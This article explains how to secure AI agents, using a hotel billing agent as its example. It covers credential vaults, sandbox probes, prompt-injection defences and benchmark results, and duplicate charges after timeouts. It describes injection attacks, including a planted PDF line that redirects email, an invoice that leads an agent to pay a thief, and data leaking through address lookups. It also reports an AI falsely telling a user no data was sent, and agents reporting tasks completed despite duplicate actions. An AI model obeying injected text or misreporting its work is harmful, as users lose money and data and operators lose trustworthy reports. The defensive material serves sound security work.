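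Anthropic's proxy follows the same idea by fetching tokens from a vault and making the outside call. AgentCore Identity also stores users' access tokens, but it lets agents retrieve them, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, a repost of an AWS article. IAM Identity Blog's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime with IBM Verify, HashiCorp Vault, MCP Server* describes a healthcare design in which the agent's code, but never the model, receives a clinician's token and forwards it to a tool server, which exchanges it for another.

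| Where the credential is | Can injected text expose it? | Can malicious code in the sandbox take it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's context | Yes, because the model can repeat it | Yes, if the model has written it into a script or file |
| In the agent's code or its sandbox | Yes, through a tool that can read it | Yes |
| In a proxy outside the sandbox | Only if an outside system sends it back | No, but the code can send requests through the proxy |

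### Sixteen probes of one vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in Corvic's sandbox could find or redirect a key. They ran one experiment with a connector to FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and another with a connector to GitHub. They wrote down the expected outcome of each probe beforehand.

The design needed both positive and negative controls. If the code finds no key anywhere, the vault may be hiding it, or the sandbox may have no working connection. The positive control, an authenticated call that must succeed, rules out the second explanation. The negative controls were requests to places that should never receive the key, including "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive.

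| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Request to GitHub that needs authentication, with no key in the code | Succeeded |
| The request as the code prepared it, before sending | No key |
| 20 environment variables and the file that lists them | No key |
| 12 usual file locations for credentials | None of the files existed |
| Three echo services | No key sent back |
| OpenAI's list of models, an unrelated service that requires a key | Refused for missing authentication |
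| Metadata services of Amazon's and Google's clouds | No answer within six seconds |

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector didn't work. The vault held the right key but was set up to send it in a header (a labelled line that accompanies a web request), while FRED expects it in the web address. FRED returned a message that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues count this separately, as a functional failure that exposed nothing.

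The failure also weakens part of the security result. The file searches and the attempts to reach the metadata services took place in the FRED experiment, where no authenticated call succeeded. Only the GitHub experiment shows that a working key stayed hidden from the code, and it covers one connector.

The researchers did not test browser tools, access token renewal, a compromised destination, or redirects, in which an approved host forwards the request elsewhere. They ran no repeated trials and did not check how the vault encrypts its keys, separates tenants or records access. They describe the work as a functional check and warn against reading it as a pass rate or a certification. They were also testing their own company's product. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout argues, in a point about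 AWS that also applies here, that customers need their own way to test security controls when one provider supplies both those controls and the agents' environment.

### A safe key can still do harm

The vault keeps the processor's key secret, but it adds that key to any request for the processor's server. If the key allows refunds and a planted email leads the billing agent to issue one, the vault will authenticate the refund. Similarly, the mail connector can reach only the mail server, but that server will deliver the hotel's accounts to any address. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it occurs even though the agent never sees the key.

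Kenney and colleagues' own ratings reflect this. They scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12 and an over-privileged connector from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but their order makes sense because a key with write permission keeps that permission after it moves into a vault.

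Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, investigated an incident that shows the danger of a token with broad access. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that attackers obtained a token that covered a whole account and had no limits on the source or number of requests. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases within one hour, although Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

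A vault also puts many keys in one place. Amazon reported that from 3 October 2026, attackers used AI agents to find exposed AI applications on the internet, extract their API keys and test them. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* adds that the stolen keys paid for the model calls behind further thefts. The attackers preferred gateways that held keys for several providers, and they also tried to trick applications into contacting cloud metadata services. Amazon took much of this from the attackers' own records and could not verify every theft. The attackers' preference for gateways with many keys is still a good reason to keep a vault off the public internet and to store each tenant's keys separately.

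### Choices for a builder

With a *per-user identity*, the agent presents a token that represents the person it works for, and the outside system applies that person's permissions. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which sales and finance staff use the same agent. Salesforce returns only the records that each employee may see, whatever the agent requests. With a shared identity, every request to Salesforce would come from the same caller, so the execution service would have to filter the records itself. Per-user tokens take more work to set up and renew, and some systems don't support them. A card processor may have an account only for the hotel company, so the proxy has to record which person and run each charge belongs to.

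A per-user token can still give an agent more access than its job needs. In November 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote that an agent should have at most its employee's permissions and that many jobs will need less, according to Observer. The billing run needs access to only one hotel and doesn't need to issue refunds, even if the finance manager is allowed to see 20 hotels and issue refunds. Giving each agent a separate identity makes it easier to assign narrower permissions. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS has announced a service for this, AWS IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials.

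A key's scope should separate reading from writing, and the proxy should refuse any operation that isn't on an approved list. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance in which specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call refusal by default the most critical pattern for agent security. For the billing run, the list might allow charges to three named customers, with a maximum amount for each. Someone has to update it for each new customer. The specialists also recommend keeping backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach them, which limits the damage if the list allows too much.

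A one-hour token need not interrupt a six-hour run, because the proxy can renew it without involving the agent. Short lifetimes help less with a metadata service, because code still running in the sandbox can request new credentials when the old ones expire.

A sandbox is safest without a role, because then there are no role credentials to steal. AgentCore's Code Interpreter and browser can run without one. Runtime and the harness require a role, so the customer can only narrow its permissions. BeyondTrust also recommends restricting the permission to run commands inside the microVM to a short list of approved identities. That permission doesn't work on a runtime that identifies its callers by signed tokens instead of AWS permissions. AWS advises customers not to pass package names from a model or an untrusted source to the installation helper.

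Logs need particular care because the records that reveal a theft can also contain the stolen credentials. By default, AWS's CloudTrail log shows who created an AgentCore resource but not who ran commands in it. Customers can turn on extra events that record the caller, though not the commands. To see the code run in a Code Interpreter, they must also turn on application logs, which include the output. In BeyondTrust's test, that output included the role's credentials, which anyone who could read the log could have used until they expired.

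*Redaction* removes secrets before the service writes the log entry. Kenney and colleagues recommend stripping authorization headers, cookies, keys in web addresses and signed links, while keeping the connector's identifier, the decision to allow or refuse, and a number that links related entries. Keys in web addresses are easy to overlook, and once the FRED connector is corrected, every valid request to FRED will have the key in its address, so a log of full addresses will include it. Redaction can also remove information an investigator later needs, so the service should test it on real failures, including error messages.

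*Rotation* means replacing a key and cancelling the old one. The coding assistant recommended it because it makes every copy of the old key useless, including copies nobody has found. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, likewise advised affected users to replace their credentials after it detected unauthorized access to stored secrets. If the card key exists only in the proxy, the hotel company can replace it there without changing the agent.

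A planned rotation can leave the old key working until runs in progress switch to the new one. After a leak, the company should cancel the old key at once and accept that some charges will fail. Cancelling the key may not be enough if the attacker still controls the sandbox, so the specialists from AWS and SANS also recommend suspending the agent's sessions and blocking its outgoing traffic at the same time.

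## Limiting what injected instructions can do

A vault keeps the card processor's key secret, but the billing agent can still use the key through the proxy, and text from outsiders can influence how it uses it. In a *direct* prompt injection, the text arrives in the user's message, for example when the finance manager pastes in a prompt from a website. In an *indirect* injection, the agent finds the text while working, in an email, a PDF, a web page or a tool's description. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, consider indirect injection harder to handle for agents with tools.

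Orders and documents reach the model in one sequence of text, with no firm boundary marked between them. Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers typed database commands into web forms and careless programs pasted those commands into their own queries. Programmers solved this with *parameterized queries*, which fix the structure of a query before adding the user's words. That works because a database language has a grammar that lets software tell a command from a value, which ordinary language lacks. A request to forward the accounts is an order when the manager writes it and only data when a supplier does, though the words may be identical.

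*Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, says that most of the well-known attacks are still research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study that found malicious injection attempts on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### From a supplier's PDF to a tool call

Suppose someone has tampered with a laundry supplier's PDF invoice in the hotel's correspondence, adding a claim that the month-end summary must also go to an outside auditor at a given address. The agent opens the PDF to see whether any laundry belongs on the airline's bill. An ordinary harness passes the whole text to the model, which may then emit a `send_email` call with the extra address. If it does, the harness carries out the call and sends the hotel's accounts outside the company.

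Code could stop this at six points:

1. Before the agent opens the PDF, the harness can fix the steps of the task, so that nothing in the document adds another.
2. When the text arrives, a filter can delete sentences that look like instructions.
3. Before the text reaches the model, the harness can mark it as untrusted or send it to a separate model that has no tools.
4. When the model emits the call, a policy can check the tool and the recipient against what this task needs.
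5. Before the call runs, the harness can show the manager every recipient and wait for approval.
6. On the way out, the mail proxy can refuse any address that is not on its list.

The filter has to recognise the sentence as an attack. A check on the recipient works however the attacker words the sentence.

Filters may also miss some kinds of text altogether. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven programs that connect models to MCP tools and found that five did not check tool descriptions for hidden instructions before passing them to the model. Six of the seven ran the same model but had different outcomes, so the software around the model affected the results.

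### Filters, markers and training

Much of the published evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Agents work in simulated versions of an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark puts hostile text where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. It then checks whether the attack changed the simulated system, for example by moving money. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple, and they don't change in response to a defence. A low attack success rate on the original set therefore shows only that a defence stops those particular texts.

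*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Attack success had been reported as near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used several kinds of automated attack. In one, a language model wrote variations on an attack, tried them against the defence and built on the most successful. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

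| Kind of defence | Example | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text or repeating the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Training the model to resist | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for the fixed attacks |
| Detecting injections with a classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Detecting injections with a classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
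| Running the model a second time on a harmless task and comparing its tool calls | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers chose a different attack and sometimes a different benchmark for each. The attackers also had ample computing power and, against the classifiers, could see how suspicious each attempt looked. On a selection of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively in all. Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks.

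*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a less powerful attacker, who learns only how often an attempt works and gets six rounds of revision. A thief could learn this by watching for payments into his own account. The table gives results for two of the paper's five models, on 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 attack cases. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's original attack, and "done" is the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack. The DeepSeek figures for ROPE come from adding up the published results for separate groups of tasks.

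| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: fixed | Adapted | Done | DeepSeek V4 Flash: fixed | Adapted | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 22.6% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Spotlighting (markers around outside text) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 75.4% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
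| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 45.6% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter (a model removes instructions) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 2.3% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| Progent (permission rules for each task) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT (planned steps, checked by a model) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 59.6% |
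| CaMeL (fixed plan and tagged values) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| ROPE (checks where arguments came from) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 73.7% |

The adapted attack sometimes does worse than the fixed one because the test required a newly written text every time. A real attacker could use whichever works better. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences mean little.

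A perfect score against fixed attacks can be misleading. PIGuard stopped all of them, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed attack put an explicit instruction in the bill, and PIGuard deleted most of that instruction. The adapted attack listed the thief's account as the bill's payment details, as an ordinary invoice would. PIGuard deleted nothing, and the agent paid the thief and reported the bill as settled. PIGuard also removed text that agents needed for legitimate work, which is why so many tasks failed even without an attack.

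The reminder is one sentence that tells the agent not to follow instructions in the text below it. It did little to protect GPT-4o-mini, an old model. On DeepSeek, it cut successful attacks by about two thirds without reducing the number of tasks completed, so an operator has little reason to leave it out.

How much the user's request specifies also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had named the action and every detail. The rate was 31.1% when the agent had to read details such as the amount from a document, and 54.2% when the user let the document determine the action, though the last group had only 24 cases. The billing run belongs mostly in the middle group. If the manager instead told the agent to deal with whatever the inbox contained, the run would belong in the last group.

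Training has made models considerably better at resisting injected instructions. With no added defence, 0.3% of the fixed attacks and 1.8% of the adapted ones succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. But an attacker can usually try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments, where attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted much longer than others. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can send a hotel a hundred emails for almost nothing, and training sets no upper limit on the damage when one of them works.

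### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 design that doesn't need to recognise an attack. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the billing run would work like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the correspondence, extracts the amounts, charges the three customers and emails a summary to the manager.
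2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. When the program needs something from the PDF, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and only answers the question, for example with an amount.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags on the arguments.

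The sentence about the auditor now reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add an email to the program, because the program is already written. It can still corrupt the answer that the quarantined model returns, so the tags are necessary.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an attack that works without tags. The quarantined model is given an email and some private notes and has to draft a reply. An injection in the email makes the model copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends. The attacker gets the notes without adding a tool call. With tags, the interpreter blocks the message. The arguments of the refused call may still reveal something about the notes if the attacker can see them, but the tool's name alone does not. Error messages that outsiders can see should therefore leave out the arguments.

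The tag stays with a value wherever the program uses it. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent replies to whoever sent an email. An injection in that email can't change the subject or body of the reply, but the recipient's address comes from the email, so it remains untrusted. The operator has to decide whether to allow such an address. The decision is easy for the billing run, because the manager's address comes from the login and the run needs no other recipient.

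This protection can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the original evaluation, which Narisetty and colleagues summarise, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84% without it, and CaMeL made the model process almost three times as much text. Ma and colleagues found far larger drops with CaMeL, from 89.5% of tasks to 38.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 77.2% to 52.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but the DeepSeek result suggests that using a newer model does not guarantee this.

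Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the model writes the whole plan before the first screenshot. Making such an agent useful took about as much engineering as building a conventional one. Some tasks also inherently depend on untrusted text. If the airline's email determines whether the hotel may charge for a cancelled room, the plan has to either let that email influence the charge or stop and ask the manager.

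Information can escape without passing through a tagged value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a paper from the vendor SentinelAI, describes a program that leaks a secret number by contacting an outside server that many times. If the billing program fetched a page from the laundry's website once for every unpaid invoice, the laundry could count the visits. CaMeL also trusts the user's own message, so it offers little protection against a malicious prompt that the manager pastes in.

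McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. A service that wants this protection would probably have to build it itself. Building it is more realistic for a billing run that repeats the same steps every month than for a general assistant.

### Fewer permissions for each task

A less drastic approach lets the model plan as it goes but restricts the tool calls it can make. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. Its developers reported that this cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

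Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three of AgentDojo's four settings. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Progent's weak point is the model that writes its rules, because that model can widen them during a run after reading tool outputs. The researchers therefore tried an injection that presented the harmful action as a necessary, already authorized step. It succeeded in 2.6% of cases, fewer than the standard attack. They warn that the gentler wording may have been less persuasive to the agent, so the result is weak evidence of how well a better attack could do.

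How much these rules obstruct work depends on the task. In AutoDojo's main test, Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate by only 3.5 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. The billing run is predictable enough for engineers to write its rules by hand, which would also remove the rule-writing model that an attacker could mislead.

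*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a similar gate for agents that run operating-system commands. Over 313 cases, attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, and the gate wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. When Jing ran a sample of the attacks for real, a similar share got through, but often not the same ones as before. The work has one author and no independent replication so far.

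ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, comes from outside content rather than from the user. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 4.4% of cases, and the completion rate fell by about seven points. Four of ROPE's five authors also worked on AutoDojo, so this comparison is not fully independent.

The billing service can go further and remove the recipient argument from the tool, as the hotel system did with `hotel_id`. A tool called `email_summary_to_manager` would take the address from the login, so the sentence in the laundry's PDF could not change where the summary is sent.

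### Separating private data, outside text and outward actions

Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world the *lethal trifecta*. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an injection. The *Agents Rule of Two* extends the idea to other harmful actions. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things in the outside world.

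The billing agent has all three, but the hotel company could divide the job between two agents. The first would read the PDFs, without access to the accounts, the card processor or email, and return only invoice numbers and amounts in a fixed format. The second would see those values and the accounts and make the charges, but would never read the suppliers' text. The format is fixed because free text could carry the injection from the first agent to the second. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection that spreads between agents this way after an attacker plants it in a database.

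An agent's saved notes need the same care. If the reading agent stores the laundry's sentence as a fact about the supplier, it will reappear in next month's run. McKerchar therefore recommends logging every write to an agent's memory as a security event.

He gives no measured attack rate for the Rule of Two. A single figure would be hard to produce because the rate depends on how strictly a service applies the rule. He reports that companies have abandoned trials of agents because the restrictions left the agents unable to do anything useful.

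### Two approvals that leaked secrets

Checking each action separately can miss an attack that combines several actions. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* described tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on agents that review proposed software changes. He tested the agents on the public code repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in configurations that the vendors shipped or recommended.

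In the pattern he describes, an outsider submits a change with what looks like a tidy bug report, and the agent takes some commands from it. The harness approves the commands because they only read information, then posts their output to the public discussion, as it does by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they publish whatever the commands have read. Anthropic's system disclosed secrets this way.

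Meged says Anthropic fixed each problem he reported and paid him for it, but he used every fix to work out where to look next. His final method didn't need to connect to a server he controlled. In Google's tool, the harness didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had configured, and the advisory for this flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. In OpenAI's tool, one stage of a job could leave behind data that a later stage trusted. All of this is Meged's account, and the article doesn't say whether anyone else had used the flaws.

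He proposes checking again wherever one step uses the result of another. In the billing run, reading the hotel's ledger and answering a question from the laundry are each harmless, but quoting the ledger in the answer is not. The mail proxy therefore has to check where a message's contents came from as well as who will receive it, which is the information CaMeL's tags record.

### A network limit with a gap

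If an injection gets past the other checks, a limit on outgoing connections can still keep stolen data from leaving. The service lists the destinations a task needs and blocks everything else. McKerchar points out that such a list conflicts with research and web browsing, and that somebody has to update it for each new integration. These problems are smaller for the billing run, which needs only the hotel's accounts, the card proxy and the mail proxy.

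The service also has to test that the limit works. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes how data could leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had designed that environment to have no direct internet access, and ordinary connections failed. But address lookups still worked, and programs could hide data in them, as they could in AgentCore's Code Interpreter.

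The attack started with a malicious prompt that the user pasted in, or with a custom version of ChatGPT that contained one. In a demonstration, a user gave a "personal doctor" a file of laboratory results, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. ChatGPT did not ask for approval, because it did so only when data left by an official route. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. The attacker could also use the same channel to send commands back into the environment.

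OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The report doesn't mention any real victims.

A builder can test for this kind of gap by placing a harmless marker in the sandbox and trying to send it to an outside server. The test should cover address lookups and any internal service that can make its own requests, such as a package store, and is worth repeating after each change to the sandbox. Even a network limit without gaps would not stop an email to the false auditor, because the mail proxy is an approved destination.

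### What a person can catch

A manager may well stop the email if the approval screen shows the auditor's address. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline displayed every argument of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. In their demonstration, stolen credentials were in the part of the argument that was out of view.

Kodathala and colleagues used language models as the approvers in their test, so the available measurements don't show how often real people would notice. A busy manager may do worse, and a stored approval from an earlier task can let the call through without showing a screen.

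McKerchar suggests approving safe, frequent actions automatically and asking a person about rare, irreversible ones. He estimates that each request to a person delays the work by seconds to minutes.

### A wrong charge within the rules

Suppose all of these controls work, but the agent receives an email, apparently from the airline, saying that the agreed crew rate fell from €120 to €90 a night at the start of the month. The agent multiplies 75 nights by the lower rate and charges the airline €6,750 instead of the €9,000 it owes.

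The email contains no instruction that a filter could find. The agent has followed its plan, used a permitted tool, charged the right customer and stayed below the maximum amount. No data has gone to a forbidden address. The manager might approve the figure because it looks plausible.

CaMeL would tag the new rate as untrusted, but somebody still has to decide how the policy treats untrusted rates. A policy that rejects every amount based on correspondence will also reject a genuine change of price. The hotel can avoid this error by taking rates only from the signed contract in its own system and asking the manager about any difference. This check doesn't help with facts that exist only in correspondence, such as the airline's claim that two of its crew never arrived.

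False information can also end up in the summary. If a customer's letter says that a disputed invoice has been settled, the agent may repeat this to the manager without making any forbidden call. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do nothing about misleading text, and CaMeL is explicitly not designed to address it.

The task's permissions still limit how much such an attack can cost. If the agent can charge only three customers, once each and up to a fixed amount, the email can distort no more than one month's bills at one hotel.

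## Making each action take effect once

A single-use approval can stop the billing agent from charging the building firm twice, but it doesn't help when the card processor fails to respond. By then the service has used up the approval, and nobody knows whether the firm has paid.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

A timeout means only that no reply came in time. The request may never have reached the processor, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the processor may have taken the money and sent a reply that got lost. The harness receives the same error in each case. Some other errors are just as unclear. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, advises treating any general server error (code 500) as an unknown outcome, because the charge may have gone through anyway.

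A careful agent would check before trying again. Suppose it charges the building firm $500, and the request gets stuck in a queue.

| Time | What happens | Money taken so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness sends the charge | $0 |
| 30 s | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout | $0 |
| 35 s | The agent looks up the firm's charges and finds none | $0 |
| 40 s | The agent sends the charge again, and it goes through | $500 |
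| 90 s | The original request leaves the queue and also goes through | $1,000 |

The lookup at 35 seconds was accurate, since the processor hadn't taken any money by then, but it couldn't show that a charge was still on its way.

### Why a check can fail and a key can work

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. In the proof, the agent sees a timeout and an empty lookup whether the network has lost the original request or only delayed it.

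If the request is lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within a time $T$ after the timeout. If the request is only late, the agent has seen exactly the same things by that point, so it sends the charge again here too. Then the original arrives and the customer pays twice. Let $\delta$ be the time from the timeout until the original takes effect, and $\lambda$ the time a change needs to show up in a lookup. A duplicate is certain whenever

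$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

In the timeline above, the check can't help because the agent resends 10 seconds after the timeout, and the original lands 60 seconds after the timeout.

An agent can avoid this by leaving the job unfinished, for example by asking a person to deal with it. It can also wait if the processor guarantees a maximum delay. Once that delay has passed and any change would be visible, an empty lookup means the charge didn't happen. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

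With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't need to know what happened to the original request. If the processor makes at most one charge per key and answers a repeat with the original result, the agent can resend the charge with the same key until it gets an answer. Resending until the processor confirms the charge ensures that it happens at least once, and using the same key for every copy, including the one in the queue, prevents a second charge. In the timeline, the processor would take $500 at 40 seconds and recognise the request that arrives at 90 seconds as a repeat.

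Li's proof also requires the service to resume an interrupted batch of writes where it stopped. Otherwise, a retry could repeat the writes already made or omit the rest.

### How often agents repeat a write

Li, who works at Microsoft, measured this with a benchmark called LIMBO. It simulates six services: billing, email, social media posting, support tickets, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out ordinary office tasks, such as billing two or three customers and notifying the finance team. The simulator causes a fault during one of the writes and keeps its own ledger of every change that takes effect. A second charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

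The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in a minimal harness and three production ones: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. Of the twelve fault types, seven leave the agent unsure whether all or part of a write took effect. Another delivers a request twice while the agent sees an ordinary success. The other four are clear refusals, such as a rate limit.

In the main test, every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Li classed six of the nine models as frontier, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two as weaker, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. The combined figures exclude the ninth, GPT-4.1, because it completed only part of the test.

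| What the agent sees | What has happened | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The write took effect and the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error | The write took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout | The request is still on its way | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% for both |

The frontier models did well when a lookup could reveal what had happened, because they nearly always checked before resending. When a write had not taken effect, agents finished the task in 99% of episodes and created duplicates in only 0.6%, so they weren't just avoiding risk.

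The same habit failed when a request took effect late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post, received a timeout, checked the recent posts and published again. The original post then appeared, 90 seconds after Claude sent it. Claude reported the task as completed, as agents did in 90% of episodes with a duplicate.

Waiting a little longer didn't help either, as all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lookups that ran two or three minutes behind the real records. They allowed for that delay but counted it from the error, before the original request had taken effect.

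The models differed more on late requests than on double delivery. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of late requests, and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. When the network delivered requests twice, all eight models duplicated 74% or 75% of them. The agent receives no error in that case, so only a key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate.

A lookup can make things worse. Frontier models duplicated 28% of non-repeatable writes when the lookup was current and 31% when it lagged, but only 13% when there was no lookup. Without a lookup, they asked a simulated operator for help in 87% of cases. That operator could see the true outcome and always reported it honestly, which a real colleague may not be able to do.

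All these percentages come from episodes with a deliberate fault, so they don't estimate how often duplicates occur in normal operation. The services were simulated, and nobody else has repeated the study.

### What the instruction changed

Li also ran six models without the sentence that asked for each action to happen exactly once. Everything else stayed the same.

| Fault | Duplicates with the instruction | Duplicates without it |
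|---|---|---|
| A lookup can show what happened | 12% | 22% |
| The request is late | 58% | 71% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The instruction made agents more careful. When agents could look up whether an action had already taken effect, the instruction helped weaker models most, reducing their duplicate rate from 51% to 29%. The rate for frontier models fell from 7% to 4%. The instruction also prevented some duplicates of late requests. It made almost no difference to double delivery, where the agent had no sign that anything was wrong.

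More detailed advice added little. In another test, four models were given five extra sentences telling them to check before repeating an action and to reuse the same key. The weakest model's duplicate rate fell from 40% to 32%, while the others' rates changed by three percentage points or less. Accurate tool descriptions seem to matter more. When Li removed their statements about how far each lookup lags behind, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%.

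### Keys compared with waiting

In the original LIMBO, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted idempotency keys. Li then let every non-repeatable write accept one and documented the option in the tool descriptions. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double delivery.

The agents attached a key in 98% of these episodes without further prompting. Most of the remaining duplicates of late requests occurred because the agent sent its first attempt without a key. In two cases the agent changed the key when it retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate. The harness should therefore assign the keys and ignore any the model makes up.

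Li also tested harness code that waits before it checks. The wait starts when the harness sends the original request and includes extra time for slow lookups. In the table, success means the task finished without a duplicate, and times are average simulated minutes per episode.

| Method | Late by 90 seconds: success | Time | Late by 40 seconds to 2 hours: success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
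| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write, with help from the harness | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting works very well when the maximum delay is short and known. It did slightly better than keys here, because agents didn't always use keys correctly. When delays could reach two hours, waiting an hour still left a duplicate in 16% of episodes. Li chose this range of delays, so the figures would differ for a real service.

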